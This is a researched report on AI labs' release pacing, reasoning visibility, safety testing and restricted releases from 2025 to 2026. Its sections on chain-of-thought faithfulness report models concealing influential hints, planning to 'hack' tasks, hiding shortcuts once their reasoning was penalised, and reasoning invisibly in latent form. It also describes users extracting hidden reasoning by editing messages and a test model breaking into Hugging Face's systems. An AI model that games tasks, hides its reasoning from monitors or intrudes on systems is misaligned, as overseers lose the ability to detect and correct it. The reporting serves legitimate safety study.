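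There is better evidence that R1 caused this change than that it hurried o3-mini's release. In his Reddit session on 31 January, Altman promised that OpenAI would very soon show the model's reasoning in more detail, and he credited R1 with changing the company's thinking. *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (Jackson, 2025) also presented the update as coming in the wake of R1. OpenAI had published no earlier plan to show more, so nobody can calculate how many days sooner the change came because of R1. OpenAI could respond quickly because it only had to change what it displayed, which takes far less work than finishing a model.

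### Raw reasoning at Google and Anthropic

Google was showing raw reasoning before R1 came out, so R1 did not prompt it to start. In December 2024, it released an experimental model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and let people read the model's raw thoughts in AI Studio, its website for developers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, also showed its raw thoughts. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* describes the visible reasoning as one of that model's key advantages over o1 and o3.

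In May 2025, a Google employee wrote in a developer forum thread called *Massive Regression* that Google's API had not returned raw thoughts for the last few months. Developers could therefore read the reasoning in AI Studio but could not use their own software to collect it in bulk.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model with a separate reasoning mode, on 24 February 2025, and showed users the model's raw reasoning. *Claude's extended thinking* (Anthropic, 2025) gives three reasons for this: users could check answers more easily, researchers could look for contradictions between the model's reasoning and its answer that might indicate deception, and many people found the reasoning interesting to read. Anthropic had not applied its usual character training to the reasoning, and it warned that users might find it impersonal, half-baked or wrong.

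If the reasoning touched on a subject such as dangerous weapons or cyberattacks and the potential for harm was high, Anthropic encrypted the rest of it and told the user it was not available. Anthropic also worried that people could study the reasoning to design better jailbreaks. More speculatively, it worried that models might learn during training that people would read their thoughts, and start hiding some of them. Anthropic called visible reasoning a research preview and said it would reconsider it for future models.

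Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet 35 days after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have influenced Anthropic's decision to show the model's raw reasoning text, but Anthropic did not mention DeepSeek, and the only evidence of influence is the timing.

### The return to summaries

Google replaced the raw thoughts in AI Studio with summaries on 20 May 2025, the first day of its I/O conference. Two days later, at its first developer conference, Anthropic launched Claude 4, which also showed summaries. Both companies were saving announcements for their conferences, so the close timing doesn't necessarily mean that one was following the other.

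| Date | Model | What people could read |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview | A summary in ChatGPT, nothing through the API |
| December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Raw text in AI Studio |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Raw text |
| 6 February 2025 | OpenAI o3-mini | A longer summary in ChatGPT |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Raw text, with rare passages encrypted |
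| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Raw text in AI Studio, none through the API |
| 20 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Summaries in AI Studio and the API |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude 4 | Summaries, with raw text for some customers by arrangement |
| November 2026 | Newest Claude models, through the API | Nothing by default, a summary on request |

After Google's change, developers who used the API got summaries of the model's reasoning, having previously received none of it, while people who used AI Studio lost access to the full text.

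Anthropic's change was fairly small at first. In its launch post for Claude 4, Anthropic said a smaller model would condense long chains of thought, which was needed only about 5% of the time because most were short enough to show in full. Customers who needed the raw text could ask the sales team for "Developer Mode". Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept returning its full reasoning, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), so people could still study the older model.

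Anthropic later became much stricter about showing reasoning. *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, states that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. Models up to Claude Opus 4.6 return a summary by default, but newer ones, starting with Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, return an empty field unless the developer asks for a summary. Anthropic offers the empty setting mainly because it lets answers start to appear sooner. On several recent models, the API may also refuse a request to repeat the reasoning in the answer, labeling the refusal "reasoning_extraction".

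Google still returned thought summaries with its next generation of models. In *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a developer using Gemini 3 Pro complained that the summaries had suddenly stopped arriving through one of two ways of calling the API. *What Is Reasoning*, an August 2026 essay by a developer, describes reasoning as usually hidden except in open-weight models. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computer, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, can read everything it writes. Outsiders could therefore still read raw reasoning, but mostly only from models some months behind the best ones.

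### Distillation and the other reasons for secrecy

The main competitive argument for hiding a chain of thought is that rivals could use it for distillation, which means training their own models on a stronger model's output. Raw reasoning is more useful for this than final answers because it includes the steps that led to them, along with mistakes and how they were caught. DeepSeek's distilled versions of R1 had already shown how well training on such reasoning works. A summary is less useful than the full reasoning because it leaves out many of the steps.

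Anthropic did not name distillation in its statements about Claude 4. It told Axios that it wanted to keep the reasoning visible to users "while better securing our models" (*Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown*, 2025). Its documentation from the time, quoted in Willison's *Updated Anthropic model comparison table*, refers only to "preventing misuse", which could mean jailbreaking, distillation or both.

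By 2026, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explicitly described distillation campaigns that used thousands of fake accounts to copy the abilities of advanced models, "especially thinking". The API gives developers an encrypted copy of Claude's earlier reasoning, which they send back with each new message so that Claude can continue a long conversation. Some users had found that they could get Claude to reveal this reasoning by editing the messages before it.

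Anthropic responded by making the API reject the encrypted reasoning if anything earlier in the conversation had changed. It began with accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, where it saw the most abuse, and later applied the rule to every account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. Anthropic acknowledges that developers also have legitimate reasons to edit a conversation, such as shortening it, and some of them had to rewrite their software.

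Anthropic argues that distillation is dangerous because a copy may gain the original model's abilities without its safeguards against misuse. The concern is reasonable, but Anthropic would also lose customers to a cheap copy, so the argument does not show which motive mattered more. Hiding a model's reasoning protects only what competitors cannot get elsewhere, and DeepSeek has allowed any company to train on R1's raw reasoning since January 2025. Secrecy therefore helps a company most when its model is well ahead of the open ones, which is also when outsiders have most reason to inspect it.

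The employee in *Massive Regression* gave Google's explanation, which was that summaries made the Gemini app a better product because very few people read raw thoughts there. He acknowledged that this did not explain the change in AI Studio, and wrote that Google had kept raw thoughts there because developers needed them. Someone else in the thread guessed that Google wanted to stop competitors from training on the text. Google did not confirm this, but it would fit with Google having removed the text from the API first, since the API is the easiest place to collect it in bulk.

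### What developers lost

The first post in *Massive Regression* got 107 likes, and dozens of developers described how they had used the raw text, most of them to debug their prompts. If Gemini misunderstood a request, the mistake often showed in the first paragraph of its reasoning, and the developer could correct the wording. With a summary, they had to wait for a bad answer and guess what had gone wrong. One person who needed Gemini to follow long custom instructions could no longer see whether it was doing so, and cancelled their subscription.

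Several people also found the reasoning more honest than the answers. One described thoughts in which Gemini concluded that the user was clearly wrong but decided to stay polite and positive. A summary would usually leave that out, so the user would see only the praise. Another developer wrote that R1 had become more valuable to them than Gemini.

Another complaint was that developers who see only a summary cannot check their bill, because they pay for every token a model generates, including hidden reasoning. The same is true of Claude, and Willison called it frustrating.

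Google's staff largely accepted the criticism. In *Massive Regression*, they conceded that the summaries lacked the depth people needed for debugging, said they would explore bringing raw thoughts back to AI Studio, and promised developers early notice of future changes. The employee who had explained the decision expected raw thoughts to become "a critical requirement" in the long run, as models did more of their work while reasoning.

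### How much raw reasoning reveals

A model's raw reasoning helps outsiders only if it is what researchers call "faithful", meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. When Anthropic published Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw reasoning in February 2025, it warned that models very often base decisions on factors they don't mention, so the text couldn't support strong arguments about safety.

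*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic study, tested whether a model's reasoning mentions hints that influence its answer. The researchers asked a model a question, then asked it again with a hint about the answer. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. Others were more troubling, such as a message telling the model that it had unauthorised access to a system and giving it the correct answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers could infer that the hint had influenced it, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned it.

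Models often switched to a hinted answer without mentioning the hint, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*. The two reasoning models in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, disclosed the hints more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, comparable models without a reasoning mode. The experiment used questions with short answers, which a capable model may answer without writing much down. On a long, difficult task, a model has to do more of its work in writing, so it may be harder to leave out something important.

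Anthropic could run this test on R1 because DeepSeek had made the model's raw reasoning public. Nobody outside OpenAI could have run it properly on o3-mini, which showed only summaries of its reasoning. If a summary didn't mention the hint, either the model or the summarising step could have left it out.

Raw reasoning is incomplete but can still be very informative. OpenAI found in 2025 that its models often stated plans to cheat on programming tasks, in phrases such as "Let's hack", and that a second model could read the text and flag it. In December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring a model's chain of thought could catch far more misbehaviour than monitoring only its actions and answers. But OpenAI also found that models can learn to hide their intentions and keep cheating if training directly penalises what they write in their reasoning.

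Google later made the same mistake by accident and measured this effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

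Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If the total rose by 26%, the model would take 126 by the end and mention about 80. Someone monitoring only the mentions would conclude that shortcuts had become about 10% rarer, when they had become more common. This calculation is rough because the 26% refers to features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut, not to a count of shortcuts.

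Google found the problem in a small run that was not part of any released model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty probably caused the change. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Similar accidents at other companies may have done less damage. OpenAI discovered that automated graders had been able to read the chains of thought of some recent models during training, but concluded that this had not made the models harder to monitor. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, mostly supports that conclusion. Anthropic had made the same mistake with several models, including Mythos.

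These results support half of OpenAI's original argument for hiding o1's reasoning. Grading the reasoning text during training can make it less honest, so a company that wants to monitor a model should avoid doing so. But a company can show people the text without using it in training. DeepSeek had also graded R1's reasoning, rewarding it for staying in one language.

Some models may be able to control what they write in their reasoning even without this kind of training. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any other current model on CoTControl, a benchmark that measures this ability and did not exist when Google released the model. A harmless-looking chain of thought is less reassuring when the model scores high, though a high score does not show that the model hides anything.

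In September 2026 researchers began to worry that a model might do much of its reasoning without writing it down. The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used "recurrent depth", in which a model passes its internal numbers through some of its layers repeatedly before it writes the next token. This allows extra reasoning that never appears as text, raw or summarised. OpenAI reportedly made only limited use of the technique. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who feared that companies would scale it up until models did almost all their reasoning this way.

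OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that preserving the ability to monitor chains of thought was a core goal of the company's research. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, also reports his commitment to keeping them interpretable. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to report how well people could monitor their models' reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz thought laws might be necessary to prevent a "race to the bottom", because a company that gives up readable reasoning for better performance puts pressure on its rivals to do the same.

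## Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and same-day launches, 2025 to February 2026

During 2025 the leading AI companies released models more often, which left their staff less time to test each one and outsiders less time to study it before the next came out. Google had released Bard to the public 111 days after ChatGPT, but OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only 23 days after Google's Gemini 3. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI launched competing models less than half an hour apart.

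The gaps did not shrink steadily, since o3-mini had followed R1 by 11 days. They also partly reflect how often companies released models. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.1 97 days later, on 12 November, according to the technology site 9to5Mac. GPT-5.2 followed after only 29 days. One technical reason for the faster pace, given in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is that reasoning methods can add new abilities with less training than before. A company that can improve a model in weeks will often have a new version nearly ready when a competitor launches.

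### Shorter tests and late documents

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that tests were less thorough and had fewer resources (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called this "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

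The story has eight sources, which is a lot for a story of this kind. But the comparison with GPT-4 makes the change in testing time look more sudden than it was, because OpenAI had already given GPT-4o only a week of catastrophic-risk tests in 2024. GPT-4 also waited a long time for release, so its testers could work without pressure from a launch date.

Perhaps more worrying, the staff often tested earlier versions of models instead of the final ones, according to *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, a personal website's summary of the newspaper's report. A company usually keeps training a model after those tests, and the extra training can add abilities or weaken a safeguard. OpenAI had similarly made slight improvements to o3-mini after the red teaming ended.

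When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the new version of the Preparedness Framework, published four days after the article. The document explains how OpenAI could test a model properly in less time. Every model it covers goes through automated tests, and OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest a dangerous level of ability. If a model scores lower, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, may recommend no further action. If the panel wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as red teaming by experts or a laboratory study.

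Under this system, a weak model can pass quickly without anyone skipping required tests. The risk is that the automated tests miss something and nobody then orders the slower ones. OpenAI acknowledges in the framework that any one round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, since people later find better ways of using it. That is a good reason to test for longer, but even a six-month test would give only a lower bound.

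It is hard to say how well OpenAI followed its own rules. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so "siloed" that they could never tell what the company had promised or whether it had followed through. Some of the newspaper's eight sources may have had an equally incomplete view.

Google was also slow to document Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released on 25 March 2025 without a model card (Google's name for a system card). Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, said that the release was experimental and that Google would publish the card when it made the model generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April and a longer one at the end of the month.

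An experimental label is reasonable if a company is still changing a model and only a few people can use it, but the public was using Gemini 2.5 Pro within days. The wait for its model card was much shorter than the 87-day wait for GPT-4o's system card, and little evidence connects it with any particular competitor. This case and the Financial Times report both show companies working faster in general, so neither gives the number of days by which a rival moved a launch.

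### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The April 2025 framework also lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in an area it tracks if another company releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability in that area without comparable safeguards.

A model has High capability if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical capability if it could create a new route. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI applies these levels to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It removed persuasion from the list, the area in which GPT-4o had come closest to the old release limit.

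Before using the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a competitor has released such a system. It must also judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI's announcement of the document, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), gave the same conditions. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) suggested that the company had anticipated criticism. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

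The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if people can get the same dangerous help from another. OpenAI argued similarly when it published the weights of gpt-oss four months later. An objection is that the least careful company then sets everyone else's standard. OpenAI tried to prevent this by promising to stay more protective than the competitor, but that promise would not be enough by itself.

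If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95% of attempts to get help with an attack and a competitor's blocked 50%, OpenAI could cut its own rate to 60% and still be more protective than the competitor. An attacker who tried both models once would get help from at least one of them 52.5% of the time before the cut and 70% after it, assuming the two sets of safeguards fail independently. The condition about overall risk would have to rule out such a cut, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

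The clause concerns safeguards, so it does not let OpenAI shorten its tests because a competitor has launched. It would also be slow to use, since OpenAI would first have to establish how capable the other model was and how well its safeguards worked. But competitors can influence a release less visibly, because the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to consider the "baseline risk" from similar models other companies have released whenever it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not have to announce this influence separately, although it promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

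The clause apparently still stands, but OpenAI is revising the Preparedness Framework, which contains it. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal requirements, described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. Then one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. On 18 August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, but did not mention the clause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as a rewrite, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported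 that OpenAI was preparing another version.

Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the existing framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) applies the framework to Astra's release and links to the April 2025 version. The safety section of OpenAI's website listed no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any reduction under the clause. Instead, it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

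### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, six days after GPT-5.1, and put it into Search and other products the same day. On 1 December, Altman declared a code red in a memo to staff, as Google had done in 2022, and postponed advertising and other projects so that staff could improve ChatGPT. He also told them that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week, and that it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) describes the memo, based on a report in The Information.

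Later that week, Tom Warren reported in The Verge's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* that the model was ready and that OpenAI planned to release it on 9 December. His unnamed sources said the company had originally planned the release for later in December but moved it up because of competition. Warren warned that the date could change again, and OpenAI did not reply to him in time for publication.

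TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* also said that OpenAI had originally planned to release the model later in the month and moved the launch up because of Gemini 3. 9to5Mac gave the same date. These articles probably add little independent evidence, since 9to5Mac cited Warren and TechRadar's account closely resembles his.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, told reporters they should not see it as a direct response to Gemini 3. She said OpenAI had been working on the model for many months and that the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) also reports that some customers, including Notion, Box, Shopify, Zoom and the legal software company Harvey, had been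 testing the model for "several weeks".

Most of what Simo said is compatible with Warren's report. GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Gemini 3, which is too short a time to build such a model, and Warren did not suggest that OpenAI had done so. If "several weeks" means at least three, customers had started trying GPT-5.2 by 20 November, two days after Gemini 3 came out and well before the code red. Kahn inferred that OpenAI had completed the model before Altman's memo. That may go slightly too far, because companies often revise a model while customers are trying it, but a usable version clearly existed by then.

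Altman's memo also partly supports Simo. He promised the release for the following week on the same day he declared the code red, so the staff reassignments that followed cannot have made that date possible. OpenAI could still have moved the date in late November because of Gemini 3 and declared the code red afterwards. Simo's remark about that week addresses only the code red. Her broader denial of a direct response is harder to reconcile with The Verge's report, unless she meant that OpenAI had not built the model in response to Google's.

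Some employees reportedly asked OpenAI to delay the release so they could improve the model, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, which is another sign that a later date existed. The request seems to have been about quality, and no report describes a safety test that OpenAI skipped to meet the date. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* notes that executives denied rushing the model.

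Gemini 3 most likely brought GPT-5.2 forward by about a week. The maximum is 20 days, because the latest date that counts as "later in December" is the 31st. But OpenAI would have had little reason to launch a product for businesses between Christmas and New Year, and if it had planned to release GPT-5.2 by Friday 19 December, the maximum falls to 8 days. The minimum is zero, because the original date could have been the 10th or 11th.

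### What GPT-5.2's release showed

Before 11 December, the only public support for the claim that OpenAI's new model beat Gemini 3 was a leaked memo. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 that day and published scores that supported the claim. On GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Some outside tests of GPT-5.2 were less flattering and did not show that OpenAI had clearly overtaken Google. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro the same score, 73, on its general index, and the two models also tied on its coding index. OpenAI had still improved its model a great deal on some tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed so that memorised answers are of little use, the GPT-5.2 models scored up to 54.2%, about three times GPT-5.1's score.

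OpenAI did not disclose the model's parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research, would say only that there had been improvements across the board, including in pretraining. Google had said something similar about Gemini 3. These statements were notable because some people in the field believed companies had almost exhausted the gains from pretraining.

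### Two launches on one morning

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and minutes later OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming agents. *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI GPT-5.3 Codex Launch Within Minutes* puts the gap at 20 to 27 minutes and repeats a report that Anthropic had moved its announcement forward by 15 minutes, to 9:45 a.m. Pacific time.

The claim that Anthropic moved its launch forward by 15 minutes is plausible but unconfirmed, as the account is second-hand and neither company appears to have commented on it. If the account is correct, Anthropic had planned to launch at 10:00, and OpenAI launched between 10:05 and 10:12. Anthropic would then have had some idea of when OpenAI would launch.

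Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) points out that Anthropic's launch material compared Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.2. The release of GPT-5.3-Codex made that comparison out of date almost immediately. This suggests that Anthropic did not have the new model's scores, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic knew the launch date.

OpenAI did not prepare its launch in 20 minutes, so if Anthropic influenced the choice of day, OpenAI must have heard about Opus 4.6 beforehand. It could have heard from a customer. According to Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026), a small group of customers gets each new Claude model days before the public.

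Other things could explain why both companies chose that Thursday. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* connects the launches with the companies' advertisements for the Super Bowl, held the following Sunday. A new model is more useful to an advertiser if it is released before a large audience sees the advertisement. Altman also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had helped OpenAI ship it faster. The team had used early versions to find faults in its training and analyse test results, which would have brought the launch forward whatever Anthropic did.

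### How unlikely was the coincidence?

A simple calculation shows how often launches would fall this close together by chance. Suppose competitors make *N* launches a year, each on a random one of 250 working days. The chance that at least one falls on a given day is

1 − (1 − 1/250)^*N*.

With 24 launches a year, this comes to about 9%. Eight-hour days give 2,000 working hours a year, and the 30 minutes before and after a launch add up to one hour. If launches are also spread evenly over the day, replacing 250 with 2,000 lowers the chance to about 1.2%.

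The figure of 24 is an assumption, and a real count depends on what qualifies as a launch. GovAI's data on four companies average about 47 releases a year. That average includes minor models and Anthropic's own, but the early years, when there were far fewer releases, lower it. A much narrower count would include only OpenAI's main GPT models. OpenAI released three in the six months before 5 February (GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2), a rate of six a year.

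Launch times also cluster within the day. Companies in California tend to announce products in the morning, when journalists and customers on both coasts are at work. If every launch happened between 9:00 and 11:00, half of the possible times would fall within 30 minutes of 9:45, so a launch that close would be roughly half as likely as one on the same day.

| Launches counted | Number a year | Same day | Within 30 minutes, over an eight-hour day | Within 30 minutes, if all launches are between 9:00 and 11:00 |
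|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's main GPT models | 6 | 2.4% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Assumed figure | 24 | 9.2% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| All releases in GovAI's data | 47 | 17.2% | 2.3% | 9.0% |

These chances apply to one launch chosen in advance, but people noticed 5 February because the coincidence had already happened. If Anthropic launches ten models a year and competitors launch 24, always in the same two hours of the morning, the chance that an Anthropic launch falls within 30 minutes of a competitor's at least once in a year is about 38%. If launches are spread over the whole day, it is about 11%. So a coincidence like this every few years would not be very surprising.

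The calculation assumes the companies chose their dates independently, but they probably didn't. Both may have aimed for the days before the Super Bowl, and the reported 15-minute change suggests that at least one was watching the other. Even a deliberate match would not show that either company hurried. One could have held back a finished model for two days to launch on the same morning as its competitor, in which case the rivalry would have delayed the release.

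### What a few days are worth

Launching a model 15 minutes early gives outsiders no practical benefit. Releasing GPT-5.2 a week early let people check OpenAI's claims about it sooner, but they already had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, so they gained only an extra week of whatever the new model did better. Launching earlier also doesn't make a company disclose more. Anthropic withheld the parameter count, architecture and training details of Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, just as OpenAI had for GPT-5.2.

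Publishing safety documents late can cancel the benefit of an early launch. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro arrived about three weeks after the model, longer than the most that GPT-5.2's launch could have been brought forward. If a company launches a week early but publishes its safety tests three weeks after launch, outsiders get them two weeks later than if it had kept to its original date and published everything together.

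A few days can matter much more before a launch than after it. Anthropic wrote that early customers' assessments directly shape the version it releases, and those customers have only days to assess the model. If they had five days and the company launched two days early, they would lose 40% of their time, while the public would get a model that people will use for weeks or months two days sooner.

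The stakes are higher for more capable models. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had released that it treated as High in cybersecurity, so the framework required adequate safeguards before that morning's launch. If OpenAI finds a hole in the safeguards the day before a release, it can delay the launch and fix it, but if it finds the hole a day after release, it has to assume that someone else may have found it too.

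## Claude Mythos and restricted releases, April to November 2026

On 7 April 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it did not plan to offer to the public. It described the model in detail but gave access only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI had started its own access programme before this announcement, although its release of a security model to approved users a week afterwards looked like another hurried response. The main delays later in the year came from the US government and from OpenAI's own tests.

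### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access so they could look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source programs. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned.

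Many partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks. One partner was Google, which sells competing models and could try this one when the public could not. OpenAI was not a named partner.

Anthropic said it was acting urgently because it expected other developers, possibly including less careful ones, to have similar models before long, and it wanted the owners of important software to fix its flaws first. Competitors were therefore part of its reason for acting. But it did not mention any particular launch or any earlier plan for announcing the model, so there is no known planned date to compare with the actual one.

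Anthropic also said it eventually wanted people to be able to use models of this class safely and at scale. It planned to try new safeguards on an upcoming Opus model first, since a weaker model would do less damage if the safeguards failed.

### What outsiders could check

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders could check only a few of them. Anthropic published technical details of some that developers had already fixed, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Experts could confirm that these flaws were real by reading the old code, but outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's claim that the model had found nearly all of them without human help and could not tell how many false alarms it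 had raised.

For many flaws that still needed fixing, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a text, and it is practically impossible to write a different text that produces the same string. Once developers have fixed a flaw, Anthropic can publish the text, and anyone can check that its hash matches, which proves that Anthropic had the text on 7 April. Until then, outsiders cannot tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious. They could much more directly check the mathematical proofs that Mythos and Astra models produced later in the year.

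A day after the announcement, researchers at the security company Aisle found that widely available models could already detect some of the same flaws, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This suggests that Mythos Preview was less exceptional at finding flaws than the announcement implied, although a flaw is easier to find once someone has announced it. Aisle's chief executive, Stanislav Fort, thought that restricting a model made more sense if the concern was its ability to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw.

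Anthropic also published a 244-page model card. It was the company's first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The public could use GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro before the full safety documents came out, but could only read about the tests of Mythos Preview, not repeat them.

### OpenAI's security model

On 9 April, Axios reported that OpenAI was finalising a cybersecurity product for a small group of partners. Axios later corrected the first version of the story, which had wrongly suggested that OpenAI would restrict its next general model. OpenAI released the product, GPT-5.4-Cyber, on 14 April. heise online's *After Anthropic Mythos* called it OpenAI's response, and Bloomberg Law covered it under the headline *OpenAI Releases Cyber Model to Limited Group in Race With Mythos* (2026).

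Four months earlier, in December 2025, OpenAI had warned that its coming models could pose a high cybersecurity risk and said it would soon explore tiered access for people working on defence, as Reuters reported in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose 'High' Cybersecurity Risk* (2025). Its models' best score on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). In these challenges, a player has to get into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text.

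OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme began as a pilot on 5 February 2026, 61 days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) invited security teams to apply for "even more cyber capable or permissive models". GPT-5.4-Cyber was that kind of model, so Mythos Preview cannot be the reason OpenAI decided to offer one.

Mythos Preview could still have moved the release date of GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI published no target date for the model, but *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) described it as preparation for more capable models due over the next few months. The first of these, GPT-5.5, came out about nine days later. If OpenAI wanted the security model in place before GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview brought it forward by about nine days at most. That purpose is inferred from OpenAI's description, and without it there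 is no firm upper limit. The product was already nearly finished on 9 April, so OpenAI had probably done most of the work before Anthropic's announcement.

Mythos may have had more influence on the size of the programme. On 14 April OpenAI said it would expand the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who is using them. This set OpenAI apart from Anthropic, which was choosing a much smaller group. OpenAI had good reason to draw that contrast publicly while Mythos was in the news, but the only evidence that it expanded the programme for this reason is the timing.

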